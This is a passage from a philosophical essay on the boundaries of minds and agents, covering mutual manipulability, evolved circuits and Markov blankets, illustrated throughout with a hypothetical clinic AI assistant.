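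Craver's test requires each intervention to be surgical, meaning that it affects the second variable only through the first. If the eye movements are part of matching the blocks, asking someone to start matching doesn't meet this requirement. A whole doesn't cause what its own parts do, so the request can't change the eye movements by changing the matching. It changes both at once, by separate routes. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed". If the eye movements are only a cause of the matching, a surgical intervention is possible.

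So only something that isn't a part can pass the strict test. This result applies to neurons as well as notebooks, and would leave thought with no physical parts. Baumgartner and Wilutzky acknowledge that the argument assumes a cognitive process is not identical with the physical processes that realise it.

We could relax the test to allow fat-handed interventions when one variable belongs to a whole and the other to the parts that realise it. But then we would need to know whether the eye movements are part of the matching before we could judge whether the experiment was fair. The results would also be ambiguous, because if one switch turns on two lamps, we learn nothing about how the lamps are related by flipping it. Baumgartner and Wilutzky conclude that experiments can show that a process is not part of cognition but never that it is, and that the choice of boundary is a pragmatic matter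 of simplicity and explanatory power. Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, also finds that the test alone can't decide whether cognition is extended.

Craver has since amended the test with Glennan and Povich. Their paper, *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, proposes that a component is something causally between the input that starts the whole's activity and the output that ends it. An experimenter can check this without intervening on the whole separately from its parts. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that the new version keeps the spirit of the old one, and *Rethinking interlevel experiments* argues that it replaces constitution with causal mediation. That might not matter to an engineer, but Adams and Aizawa's objection depended on a difference in kind between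 causing something and being part of it. On the amended account, the difference is only in a thing's position in a chain of causes.

*Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems* (2026) proposes using the original test to determine when an AI system becomes part of a person's cognition and not just a tool. In bottom-up experiments, researchers would alter the model's memory, context or training and look for changes in the person's reasoning. In top-down experiments, they would alter the person's goals or prompts and look for changes in the model's outputs and internal activity. The paper reports no results yet.

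Almost any chatbot would pass both halves, and so would a pocket calculator, since a faulty one misleads its user and the user's goals determine what it displays. The proposal therefore adds a second requirement, a high degree of integration across eight dimensions taken from the philosopher Richard Heersmink, which would have to rule out most of the systems that don't qualify. The top-down half also departs from Craver's test, which calls for a change to the activity of the whole, because changing a person's goals changes one component of the combined system.

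### Two evolved circuits

Arguments about what counts as part of a mind get mixed up with arguments about what thinking is. Electronic circuits don't have that complication. Two circuits produced by artificial evolution rather than designed show how hard it can be to list a system's parts, even when everyone agrees on what the system does.

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a chip whose cells software can rewire. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell in a 10 × 10 corner computed and how it connected to its neighbours. A computer loaded 50 random strings onto the chip in turn, scored how well each circuit told a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, and bred a new generation from the better ones with random changes. The circuit had no clock, although its cells respond within nanoseconds and each cycle of the tones lasts 1 or 0.1 milliseconds.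 By about generation 4,100, the output was a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other.

To find the working parts, Thompson first deleted from the diagram everything that had no path to the output, which removed about half of the cells and wires. Then a program held cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each clamp that did no harm. The final circuit used only 32 cells. These included some that Thompson had already deleted because they had no path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he clamped them. Clamping those in one corner had a small effect, a few stray pulses or a slight delay. Clamping another degraded the circuit severely, even though its output was connected to nothing.

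Thompson suggested that these cells acted through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. Later probing indicated that they affect the timing of signals passing next to or through them. The clamping program also could not detect the effect of clamping some cells one at a time, although clamping all of them together had an obvious effect. Thompson had to identify these cells by hand, watching an oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

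Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own, from ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. The target was 25 kHz, and 10 of 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably because they were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, which stayed steady enough during the brief sampling period. The tracks printed on the circuit board served as an aerial, connected to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms.

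In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in to measure them. Current flowed to zero volts through the oscilloscope, which had an impedance of 10 million ohms. When the researchers simulated such a circuit with a resistance in place of the oscilloscope, it worked.

Adams and Aizawa's mark of the cognitive doesn't apply here, since neither circuit thinks. If we followed their more general advice and looked at each thing's own nature, we would count nearly everything as part of a circuit. The unconnected cells are the same kind of thing as the connected ones, and an oscilloscope's input works as well as any other resistor.

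Rupert's account works well for the radio. It includes the board's tracks and switches, which persist and contribute to every circuit on the board, and excludes a PC across the room, which contributes to a few circuits by accident. It would probably also include Thompson's unconnected cells, which are there whenever the circuit runs. The oscilloscope is harder to classify, because the researchers can unplug it and take it away, but the circuit never works without it. Rupert's test is also hard to apply to a circuit that does only one thing, since he identifies a system by what works together across many different tasks.

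The oscilloscope is easier to classify by mutual manipulability. It counts as part of the circuit, because unplugging it stops the circuit and running the circuit sends current through it. The PCs are not part of the radio, because the radio depends on their signals but has no noticeable effect on them. For Thompson's unconnected cells, the clamping supplies only the bottom-up half of the evidence, because he did not record what those cells do while the circuit is telling tones apart. Temperature counts as a background condition, because warming or cooling the chip far enough spoils its performance, but sorting tones has no comparable effect on the laboratory's temperature.

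If components are whatever lies causally between input and output, the input has to be specified, and an oscillator isn't supposed to have one. If the radio signal is the input, the PCs are its source and lie outside the circuit, and the board's tracks are the first component inside. Thompson's unconnected cells would count as components if the tone affects them and they affect the output, whether or not the diagram shows a wire. All of these accounts can therefore exclude the PCs even though the PCs still determine what the circuit does, which is one reason to think that confinement depends more on influence than on membership.

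### Applying the view to the clinic's assistant

On Adams and Aizawa's view, the notes file is not part of the assistant's mind because it contains ordinary written language, as Otto's notebook does. But this presupposes that the assistant has a mind, and their conditions make that doubtful. The model's internal states did not get their meaning from anybody's agreement, which is some evidence that their content is non-derived. Adams and Aizawa would also ask whether the model follows the same processing principles as brains, and they list personal computers among the devices that don't. If the model isn't cognitive, none of the software is, and the mark of the cognitive gives a designer no boundary to enforce. If the model is cognitive, so is the second copy, because it has the same nature. Whether they make up one agent or two would then depend on how they are coupled, as Clark predicts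 in his reply.

Rupert draws the boundary around the parts that persist and work together. Suppose that, over a hundred requests from the clinic, the trained weights take part in all of them, the notes file in 95, the search tool in 60 and the second copy in 12. The weights and the notes file form the core. This is surprising, because Rupert developed his account to keep notebooks out of the mind. The file is included because the running model depends on it to carry memories from one day to the next, which a person's brain does itself. The second copy falls outside the core because it is used only now and then, like the pencil, and the buyer does because they are a person with their own integrated mind.

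The assistant's notes file passes both halves of the mutual manipulability test. If we edit the notes to say that a refrigerator holds 9°C instead of 5°C, the recommendation changes, and when the assistant works on a purchase, it writes new notes. A supplier's web page fails because the assistant reads it without altering it. The trained weights fail for the same reason, since changing them would change the advice but giving advice doesn't change them. That would make the weights a background condition, like the gecko's wall, which no one would want. We could instead treat the calculations that use the weights as the candidate part, since they change with every request. But we could equally choose the web server's activity in delivering the page, which also changes with every request.

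Software makes these experiments unusually easy. An engineer can restore the assistant to an earlier state, change one line of the file and run the same request again. Baumgartner and Wilutzky's objection still applies, however precisely the engineer controls the server. If the file is part of the assistant's research, a request to begin the research changes the whole and the part together.

The amended test is whether something lies causally between the request and the result, so the answer depends on what counts as the result. If the result is the recommendation on the screen, then the model, the file, the search tool and the second copy can all be components, but the buyer, who acts afterwards, is not. If the result is a working refrigerator in the clinic, the buyer and the supplier's delivery driver are components too.

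## The view that agents have a real statistical boundary

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others who work on the free energy principle look for a boundary that doesn't depend on choosing a task, such as buying a refrigerator, and saying where it begins and ends. They start from which things influence which, and argue that anything that persists has a statistical boundary called a Markov blanket. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, distinguish two versions of this view. On a literalist reading, blankets are actual boundaries in the world, such as the one between a cell and its surroundings. On a realist reading, they usefully approximate such boundaries. Under either reading, an engineer would be trying to find a boundary that exists, rather than only choosing where to draw one.

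### From graphs to cells

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for reasoning about networks of variables. In these networks, an arrow runs from each variable to the ones it directly influences, which are called its children. The variables that directly influence it are its parents. A variable's blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. The other parents are included for the same reason as the power surges in the burglar alarm example. Pearl's blankets can surround a variable that stands for rainfall or a share price, so they need not be physical boundaries.

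Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, gets from networks to physical things by way of distance:

1. If forces act only over short ranges, distant parts of a system don't affect each other directly.
2. Any influence between distant parts has to pass through the parts in between.
3. So once we know the states of the parts in between, the distant parts are independent.
4. The parts in between are therefore a Markov blanket.

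The standard example is a cell, whose membrane lies between the chemistry inside and outside. Friston concludes that blankets are almost inevitable wherever things interact over short distances. He simulated a "primordial soup" of simple subsystems with short-range interactions, and reports that an arbitrary example of this soup contained an organised structure with a blanket.

This explains why blankets are common, but not why everything that persists must have one. To explain that, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, consider what distinguishes a thing from its surroundings. If the inside and the outside were independent with nothing else known, they would be two separate systems. If they stayed dependent whatever else we knew, the probabilities would not separate them. A thing that is distinct from its surroundings but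 in contact with them must fall between these extremes, as conditional independence does. Friston and colleagues take conditional independence as necessary and sufficient for something to exist, in the sense that we can distinguish it from everything else.

This view is partly a matter of definition. Friston and colleagues compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, and call it a description of things "defined in a particular way" rather than a falsifiable theory. It therefore offers an alternative to distinguishing things by their material or origin, but doesn't refute those approaches.

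The Markov blanket is a good definition of a boundary because it explains why a membrane is one and a line painted across a floor usually isn't. What happens on one side of a membrane reaches the other side only through the membrane. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* treats spatial boundaries as one case of statistical independence, in which interactions depend on position. It adds that living things have evolved ways to build and repair their blankets. Whether one thing acts directly on another also seems to be a fact about the world, regardless of who observes it. Bruineberg and colleagues object that a tool for inference can't establish a physical edge, but the defenders' best evidence is this pattern of influence, which they can write down exactly.

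### The equations of motion

Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which carry influence from the outside to the inside, and active states, which carry it from the inside to the outside. In a cell, the sensory states might be those of the surface, and the active states those of the protein filaments just beneath it, which move the cell.

Let $\eta$ stand for the external states, $s$ for the sensory states, $a$ for the active states and $\mu$ for the internal states. In the version that Friston and colleagues give, they change over time as follows:

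$$
\begin{aligned}
\dot{\eta} &= f_\eta(\eta, s, a) + \omega_\eta \\
\dot{s} &= f_s(\eta, s, a) + \omega_s \\
\dot{a} &= f_a(s, a, \mu) + \omega_a \\
\dot{\mu} &= f_\mu(s, a, \mu) + \omega_\mu
\end{aligned}
$$

A dot means a rate of change. Each $f$ is the systematic part of the change, and its brackets list everything that part depends on. Each $\omega$ is a random fluctuation, independent of the other three. The internal states $\mu$ don't appear in the first two lines, so they can't directly affect the external or sensory states. The external states $\eta$ don't appear in the last two, so they can't directly affect the internal or active states.

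Conditional independence follows from this. Divide time into short steps. The probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and because the fluctuations are independent, each step contributes one factor per line. Two of these factors may contain $\eta$ but never $\mu$, and the other two may contain $\mu$ but never $\eta$. If the letters now stand for whole histories and $x_0$ for the starting states, the product has the form

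$$p(\eta, s, a, \mu \mid x_0) = G(\eta, s, a)\; H(s, a, \mu)$$

Once we fix the histories of $s$ and $a$, the joint probability of the outside and inside histories factors into a function of the outside times a function of the inside, so learning one history gives us no further information about the other.

The product splits because the blanket is divided into sensory and active states. If a single blanket state responded directly to both the inside and the outside, its factor would contain both $\eta$ and $\mu$, and the product generally wouldn't split. Observing that state would make the inside and the outside dependent, as with the burglar alarm.

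The free energy principle also describes what things with blankets appear to do. The inside and the outside keep affecting each other through the blanket, so their states become coordinated, and an observer can interpret the internal states as estimates of the external ones. Free energy is, roughly, an upper limit on how improbable the system's current states are for a system of its kind. Friston argues that internal and active states will appear to reduce free energy. One could accept the equations as an account of boundaries and still doubt that a cell estimates anything.

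### Histories instead of steady states

Independence is a property of probabilities, which can change from moment to moment. Friston and colleagues point out that a thing defined by an independence might therefore exist for only a vanishingly short time. One remedy is to require a steady state, in which the probability of finding the system in each condition stays the same while the system changes. The blanket is then a relation among states at a single moment. This approach excluded some familiar things, such as a candle flame, which Friston held in 2013 can't have a blanket because escaping gas destroys any pattern of interaction among its molecules almost at once.

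The other remedy is to apply the condition to whole histories, as in the derivation from the equations of motion, which does not refer to a steady state. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) develops the principle in this form, and *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) uses it to describe particles in open exchange with their surroundings. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a thesis, includes an earlier paper based on steady states but calls a blanket over histories the proper way to define a boundary.

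The difference matters for anything with a memory, as the clinic example shows. Suppose that on Monday the screen recommends the larger of two refrigerators. The model records the recommendation in the notes file, and the buyer remembers it. On Tuesday morning the screen is blank. The blank screen alone is not a blanket, because reading the notes would still help us guess what the buyer has in mind, since both retain Monday's message. The screen's whole history is a blanket if the buyer has no other source of information about the notes, because once we know everything the screen has shown, reading the notes adds nothing.

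It is unsettled how often a system with a blanket over its histories also has a momentary one. Beck and Ramstead say that such systems don't generally have a blanket in their steady state. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* presents a more optimistic view, citing the "sparse coupling conjecture" that sufficiently complex nonlinear systems do have one. So far there are only partial demonstrations of the conjecture.

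Considering histories is not enough to give a candle flame a blanket, because its matter keeps streaming away, so Beck and Ramstead also let the blanket move. They think people have excluded flames by assuming that a blanket must stay in one place or keep the same material. In their example, a flame travels along a fuse, and its boundary is the point between the burned and unburned parts, where the temperature reaches ignition. Each piece of the fuse is at the boundary only briefly, but the boundary lasts as long as the fuse burns. Similarly, a cell exchanges molecules with its surroundings while its surface keeps interacting with those surroundings in much the same way.

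Beck and Ramstead argue that requiring a fixed blanket was both too strict, because it excluded the flame, and too permissive, because it would count any connected stretch of fuse as a thing, lit or unlit. But letting blankets move greatly increases their number, and even a single microscopic element at one instant has one. They therefore add a version of Occam's razor, preferring the division that gives the simplest account of how the whole system changes, and have written an algorithm to look for it. With this addition, flames and cells count as things. The simplicity of the resulting description, rather than the presence of a blanket, then distinguishes a thing from an arbitrary region.

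### A secluded mind or a nested one

Philosophers of mind have used the same formalism to defend opposite conclusions about Otto's notebook. Hohwy, in *The self-evidencing brain*, assumes that everything the brain does is a way of reducing prediction error, the difference between the sensory input it expects and the input it gets. He compares the brain to someone who sees a footprint in the snow outside their window. The hypothesis that a burglar has been there explains the footprint, and the footprint is evidence for the hypothesis. But however well the hypothesis explains the footprint, it doesn't help answer someone who suggests that a hoaxer made it. Answering them takes independent evidence, and all the brain's evidence comes through the senses.

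Hohwy calls this limit an evidentiary boundary. The brain and the states of the sense organs are inside it, and whatever the brain must infer is outside, including most of the person's own body. In *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*, he describes the boundary as a Markov blanket, a term from Pearl. Sensory states are the parents of the brain's model of the world and active states are its children, and if this blanket breaks down, the agent disappears.

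Hohwy places Otto's notebook outside the boundary because Otto has to look at it and infer what it contains. He doubts that the notebook exchanges predictions and errors with the brain as the brain's own levels do with each other. He also thinks the boundary should surround whatever keeps prediction error low on average and over the long run. A person with a gun may deal better with a tiger, but the system that lasts is the person alone. If the notebook were both part of Otto's mind and something that mind represents, there would be two overlapping boundaries, and so two agents where one had seemed enough. Hohwy explains Otto's reliance on the notebook as trust, meaning that Otto expects its information to be unusually reliable and therefore favours plans that involve reading it.

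Hohwy doesn't regard these arguments as conclusive, and he grants that a brain combined with other equipment could in principle form a single system of the right kind. The argument from the long run also supports a boundary around the whole organism, most of which lies outside the boundary he draws. His position has nonetheless stayed much the same. In a preprint chapter of *The self-evidencing agent*, he describes people as causally embedded in the world but in "profound epistemic solitude".

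Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2021), in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, start from the commonsense idea that perception and action are the mind's boundaries. David Chalmers, who helped to invent the Otto example, regards this idea as the most serious challenge to the extended mind, because Otto has to read his notebook, which seems to place it outside his mind. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein restate the idea using Markov blankets and conclude that the mind's boundary is nested and sometimes encloses objects in the environment.

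Biology makes the nesting plausible. *The Markov blankets of life* describes organisms as made up of many nested systems, and a blanket can surround one cell or an animal with trillions of them. If Otto can have a blanket when each of his cells has one, it is hard to see why his own blanket should rule out a larger one around him and his notebook. *The Markov Blanketed Mind*, a blog post, says that blankets can mark a mind's boundary, but that this boundary doesn't have to go around the brain. Clark, replying to Hohwy, argues that the Markov property picks out neither a unique boundary nor a stationary one in living agents, and that this favours the extended mind.

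Clark is right about the formalism. The four equations can hold whether we draw the boundary around Otto's brain alone or around his brain, the rest of his body and his notebook. No term in them refers to a mind. Friston and colleagues do say that their principle applies straightforwardly only where the active states and the internal states each outnumber the sensory states. That restriction might rule out very simple things, but it is unlikely to distinguish Otto from Otto with a notebook.

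Clark's observation doesn't show that the larger system is a mind, however, because Otto and his coat together also have a Markov blanket. Each side therefore needs a further criterion. Hohwy relies on prediction error over the long run and on not positing extra agents. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein rely on perception and action, which they say can occur at more than one scale. Their dispute is largely the old one about what makes something part of a mind, and it doesn't require the equations.

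### The assistant's blankets

In a single run of the clinic's language model, the internal states are the model's intermediate calculations. The sensory states are the text that enters its context: the buyer's request, search results, lines from the notes file and the second copy's summary. The active states are the text it produces, including advice, search queries, new notes and instructions to the second copy. This output also joins the model's own context, which the equations permit because sensory states may depend on active ones.

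If we move the boundary outwards, some of these channels become internal and new ones take their place:

| Inside the blanket | Sensory states | Active states |
|---|---|---|
| One run of the model | All text entering its context | All text it produces |
| The model and the notes file | Requests, search results, summaries from the second copy | Advice, search queries, instructions to the second copy |
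| Those two and the second copy | Requests, search results, the technical manual | Advice, search queries |
| Those three and the search tool | Requests, pages arriving from websites, the manual | Advice, calls to websites |
| All five parts, including the buyer | Pages from websites, the manual, whatever else the buyer sees and hears | Calls to websites, orders, payments, the buyer's other actions |

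These five blankets are nested, but we could have added the parts in a different order. If the model is always inside and each of the other four parts may be in or out, there are 16 possible groups. Each group has a blanket if we list all its channels. There are also smaller blankets, such as one around a single layer of the model's network, and larger ones, such as one around the whole clinic.

So once a designer has chosen a group, the equations are a strict guide to what must go on the list of crossings, though they don't pick out one perimeter. The table assumes, for instance, that only the model can open the notes file. If the buyer can read the file, the file acts directly on something outside the agent, so it has to be an active state rather than an internal one. If the buyer can also edit it, it has to be a sensory state, because the outside never acts directly on active states, and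 the model's commands to write to the file are then the active states. The change of permissions has moved the file from the inside of the agent to its edge, although the model uses it exactly as before. This matters under a rule that patients' details must not leave the agent, because a name that was safely inside while the file was private is visible to the buyer once the file is shared.

The list must also include unintended channels. If a heavy job on the second copy slows the model down, the delay is an influence between them, so a blanket containing only their messages is incomplete. Thompson had the same problem with the unconnected cells in his evolved circuit. Identical weights in the two copies are less of a problem, because the independence is conditional on the starting states, which include the weights.

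Hohwy's criteria conflict on whether the notes file is part of the agent. The file doesn't exchange predictions and errors with the model, and the model has to read it to find out what it contains, so it looks like an outside object. But Hohwy also appeals to the long run, which favors including the file. If the buyer mentions "the one we rejected yesterday", the model can anticipate what that refers to only if it has the file. Over a month of work, the model and file together would probably predict their input better than the model alone. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein could accept both boundaries, and would leave the designer to decide which to enforce.

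The version with histories and moving blankets particularly suits software. Suppose the clinic's supplier transfers the running model to another machine overnight, along with its context and connections. The assistant no longer uses any of the original hardware, but it receives and sends the same kinds of text as before. On Beck and Ramstead's account, its blanket can move with it, as a flame's does along a fuse. A firewall around the first machine would then no longer confine the assistant.

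## The view that statistical boundaries belong to models

Bruineberg and colleagues accept the mathematics of Markov blankets but think that work on the free energy principle has changed what the term means. They distinguish Pearl blankets, which are tools for reasoning about a network of variables, from Friston blankets, which are supposed to be the real boundaries of cells and animals. They argue that the usefulness of Pearl blankets in statistics doesn't support claims about Friston blankets. If they are right, an engineer can't ask where an assistant's blanket is without specifying a model of the assistant.

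Bruineberg and colleagues compare a model to a map. Rivers and mountains on a map stand for things a walker will come across, whereas contour lines are a device for reading the map. In their view, blankets started out as a device like contour lines, but people came to treat them as real features like rivers. Alex Kiefer and Hohwy reply that contour lines do represent something real, since a walker who crosses many of them in a short distance can expect a steep climb. That is true, but the mapmaker still decided to draw lines at 300 and 310 metres and none at 305. A more careful claim is therefore that the pattern of influence in a system may be entirely real, while the choice of one blanket within it is somebody's decision.

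### Choices that come before the blanket

Writers on the free energy principle often cite Friston's simulated primordial soup as evidence that blankets form by themselves. Its particles drift in a viscous fluid, and by design a third of them exert no electrochemical force on the others. When the simulation stops, the procedure for finding a blanket is:

1. Record which particles affect which others electrochemically.
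2. Pick the eight most densely connected particles and call them internal.
3. Find their parents, their children and their children's other parents, and call these the blanket.
4. Call everything else external.

On a plot of the particles' positions, the blanket surrounds the internal particles like a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that this picture depends on many decisions. The number eight was largely arbitrary. The record leaves out the Newtonian forces, through which the particles also affect one another. A different cut-off for counting two particles as connected would have produced a different network. Friston also assumed that the soup had reached a steady state by the time he stopped it. With crowded particles and short-range forces, the internal group could be expected to have a ring of neighbours.

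Their other example is the knee-jerk reflex. When a doctor taps the tendon with a hammer, neurons in the patient's spinal cord fire and the leg kicks. They also fire if the patient decides to kick. Suppose we treat the command from the patient's brain as the inside. The spinal neurons' activity is then its child, and the hammer tap is the child's other parent, so the rule for finding blankets puts the hammer tap on the patient's boundary. We could leave out such other parents, but the remaining set would no longer guarantee conditional independence, which was the reason for using blankets.

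The same thing can happen in the clinic. Suppose we record what the assistant's model concludes about a refrigerator, what the clinic's manager tells the buyer, and whether the buyer places an order. The conclusion and the manager's instruction both influence the order, so the instruction is part of the conclusion's blanket. If we also record the message on the screen, as a variable between the conclusion and the order, the conclusion's only child is the message. The manager doesn't influence the message, so the instruction is no longer part of the blanket, even though nothing in the clinic has changed.

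Whether the model with the message is better depends on the available data, because scientists usually choose among such models by rewarding accurate predictions and penalising complexity. Bruineberg and colleagues note that brain scans, which average over small blocks of tissue, can't support a model of individual neurons. Similarly, if the clinic's records contain no messages, the simpler network may predict those records just as well.

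### From a model to the world

To get from a Pearl blanket to a Friston blanket, one needs something like the following argument:

1. In this model, the blanket variables make the inside and the outside independent.
2. The model is accurate about which things in the real system influence which.
3. There is a good reason to prefer it to other accurate models that put the blanket elsewhere, and the reason doesn't depend on already knowing where the boundary is.
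4. Being separated from everything else in this way is what makes something an agent, or a mind, with its own boundary.
5. So the blanket marks the agent's real boundary.

Statistics establishes only the first premise. The second is an ordinary empirical claim, which experiments can support. Most of the philosophical content is in the third and fourth, which Bruineberg and colleagues think writers on the free energy principle have mostly assumed without argument.

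A literalist could avoid the trouble by holding that the world itself is a network of variables, with blankets nested inside blankets. Bruineberg and colleagues allow that this might be an interesting metaphysical theory, but it would be a starting assumption that calculation could not establish. A realist makes a weaker claim but still needs a reason to prefer one model. Some realists answer that the right blankets are those around systems that minimise free energy, but this description fits too many things. It fits the Watt governor, a device with spinning weights that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, and other researchers have applied it to the Earth's climate.

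According to Lincoln Colling, cognitive scientists have made a similar mistake before. The equations that describe how one person's two wrists fall into rhythm also describe two people swinging their legs side by side. Some theorists concluded that the two people form a single system, because the equations don't allow it to be split into parts. But pendulum clocks can synchronise too, and they do so on the same wall but not on opposite walls, because a shared wall transmits vibrations between them. We can't tell from the equations alone which clocks will synchronise, so we need to know about the wall before we know where the equations apply.

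Bruineberg and colleagues suspect that researchers have confused two research projects. In inference *with* a model, as they call it, a scientist or an animal uses a model to estimate something it can't observe directly, and a blanket shows which variables matter to the estimate. In inference *within* a model, a theorist represents the animal and its surroundings as parts of one network, and the blanket is supposed to be the animal's boundary. An engineer who uses the assistant's logs to predict what the buyer will order is making an inference with a model, and a good prediction wouldn't show where the assistant ends.

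### One kind of blanket or two

In one of the more than 30 commentaries the journal printed with the article, Friston argues that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same construct, applied in one case to a fixed network and in the other to a network that changes over time. Ramstead compares this to the number 1, which is the same number among the whole numbers and the real numbers, even though no whole number lies between 1 and 2 and infinitely many real numbers do. Thomas Parr, a colleague of Friston's, agrees that the difference is in the model, and adds that some models have features, such as positions in space, that let us interpret a blanket as a physical boundary.

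These replies are convincing about the definition, but they do less to answer Bruineberg and colleagues' objection, which is mainly about what a blanket is evidence for. Friston says in the same commentary that he uses blankets to model the actual boundaries of living systems, so he still needs a reason to think that the blanket in a given model matches such a boundary.

Julian Kiverstein and Michael Kirchhoff accept that scientists choose where to put a blanket, but deny that the choice is arbitrary, since it depends on what the scientist wants to explain. Biologists often want to explain how a living thing produces and maintains its own boundary. An idealised model can represent such a boundary approximately, even if no cell literally has a Markov blanket. Kiverstein and Kirchhoff accuse Bruineberg and colleagues of a "literalist fallacy", the assumption that realists must believe in literal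 blankets. This is a good defence of realism about cells, because biologists largely agree on what needs explaining. It helps less with the clinic's assistant, because an accountant, a privacy officer and a philosopher would want to explain different things about it.

Seth and colleagues accept the distinction but think that the two uses lie at opposite ends of a continuum. A researcher can begin with a blanket as a tool for choosing which variables to study, then add details to the model, such as the processes by which a cell makes its own membrane. As the model becomes more specific about causes, it becomes more reasonable to treat its boundary as real. An engineer might likewise start with a model of the assistant that contains only its messages, then add file permissions, shared processors and response times, checking each addition with experiments. But refinement mostly supports the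 premise that the model is accurate about influences. Even a perfectly accurate model of the assistant would contain one blanket around the language model alone and another around the language model and its notes file.

That may not be a defect. Another commentator argues that we shouldn't expect a general theory of agents to yield a single boundary, and that a boundary can depend on further assumptions without being a mere tool. Friston also denies that any one blanket is privileged. Kiefer and Hohwy add that a system can contain many sets of dependencies, all of them real, though some are more interesting than others. Similarly, a city's municipal border and its watershed can both be real without coinciding.

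Kiefer and Hohwy also say that the free energy principle is interesting for explaining how organisms maintain their boundaries. They don't find it interesting as a way to tell organisms from their environments, because we can do that well enough without it. This is reasonable in biology, where people can recognise a dog without knowing what a Markov blanket is. But with the clinic's assistant, people don't agree in advance about what the agent includes. If the theory relies on our already being able to pick out the agent, it will be least useful for the systems whose boundaries we most need help finding.

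Facchin thinks this dependence makes the method circular. A Pearl blanket is always the blanket *of* some variable or group of variables, so we have to choose those variables before we can look for the blanket. Wiktor Rorot and colleagues make a related objection to the search for exact blankets. They say it requires a full mathematical description of how the system behaves, which we could only have if we had already decided what the system was. They recommend the approximate methods that machine learning researchers use to find Pearl blankets in data, which require less prior knowledge but can make mistakes.

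### Three variables in a chain

Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai also objected to the mathematics, having found inconsistent treatments of blankets in the papers in which Friston developed the principle. In the soup, Friston identified the blanket from a record of which particles directly affect which. Biehl and colleagues showed that this procedure is ambiguous and agrees with Pearl's definition only under further conditions. According to Bruineberg and colleagues, Friston and his co-authors partly accepted the criticism and have since specified more detailed conditions.

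Miguel Aguilera, Christopher Buckley and their colleagues report a more general result. They studied linear systems that have feedback loops and, like living things, are not in equilibrium. For most settings of such a system, the right pattern of direct connections did not produce a Markov blanket. A cell might affect its surroundings only through its membrane, yet its inside and outside could still be statistically dependent given the membrane's state.

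A small example shows how this can happen even without feedback between the variables. Let $e$ be outside, $b$ the supposed blanket and $m$ inside:

$$
\begin{aligned}
de &= -e\,dt + \text{noise} \\
db &= (e-b)\,dt + \text{noise} \\
dm &= (b-m)\,dt + \text{noise}
\end{aligned}
$$

The outside drifts towards zero, the blanket $b$ is pulled towards the outside, and the inside is pulled towards the blanket. Each also receives independent noise, with variance $2\,dt$ in a short time $dt$. Neither the outside nor the inside acts directly on the other, so looking only at the connections, we would call $b$ a blanket.

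We can check this at steady state, when the variances and covariances have stopped changing. The variance of $e$ is then 1. The covariance of $e$ and $b$ changes at the rate $\mathrm{var}(e) - 2\,\mathrm{cov}(e,b)$, so for it to stay the same it must be 0.5. The same method gives $\mathrm{var}(b) = 1.5$, $\mathrm{cov}(e,m) = 0.25$ and $\mathrm{cov}(b,m) = 0.875$. For normally distributed variables such as these, the covariance that remains once we know $b$ is

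$$
\mathrm{cov}(e,m \mid b) = \mathrm{cov}(e,m) - \frac{\mathrm{cov}(e,b)\,\mathrm{cov}(b,m)}{\mathrm{var}(b)} = 0.25 - \frac{0.5 \times 0.875}{1.5} \approx -0.042
$$

If $b$ were a blanket, this would be zero. It isn't, because $m$ retains traces of earlier values of $b$. Suppose we know the current value of $b$ and then learn that $m$ is unusually high. Since $b$ drives $m$, $b$ was probably higher a little while ago and has since fallen. Something may have pulled it down, so $e$ is probably low. We can therefore learn something about the outside from the inside that we can't learn from the current value of $b$ alone.

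If we know the whole history of $b$, this extra information disappears. As with Friston's equations of motion, the probability of the histories then splits into a part without $m$ and a part without $e$, so the inside and the outside are exactly independent. If we know $b$ only now and one unit of time ago, the covariance still shrinks from about −0.042 to about −0.013.

This is essentially Friston's answer to the mathematical critics. He blames the confusion on the move from fixed networks to changing ones, where the definition can apply either to momentary states or to whole histories. The answer works for the chain, but it changes the blanket from something present at every moment, like a cell's membrane, to that thing's complete history, which only an observer who remembered all of it could have.

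Friston also says that the puzzles generally come from linear systems, which he regards as special cases. Aguilera and Buckley agree that they haven't studied nonlinear systems, but they expect the gap between connections and independence to be wider there. Friston and two colleagues have proposed extra conditions that limit the circulating flows keeping a system out of equilibrium, which would guarantee a blanket at steady state. Aguilera and Buckley reply that feedback makes those conditions even less likely to hold.

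Some systems do have an exact blanket at each moment. Parr's example is three beads in a row with springs between neighbours. The energy is a sum of terms, and no term involves the positions of both outer beads. The probabilities therefore split into a left part and a right part, and the middle bead's position is a blanket for the positions of the other two. Unlike the variables in the chain, the beads act on each other in both directions. Software is often more like the chain. For example, a program writes to a log but isn't affected by the log.

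An auditor could make the same mistake with the clinic's assistant. If the auditor considers only what is on the screen now, a dependence between the notes and the buyer's plans may look like a leak when it comes from an earlier message, such as Monday's recommendation.

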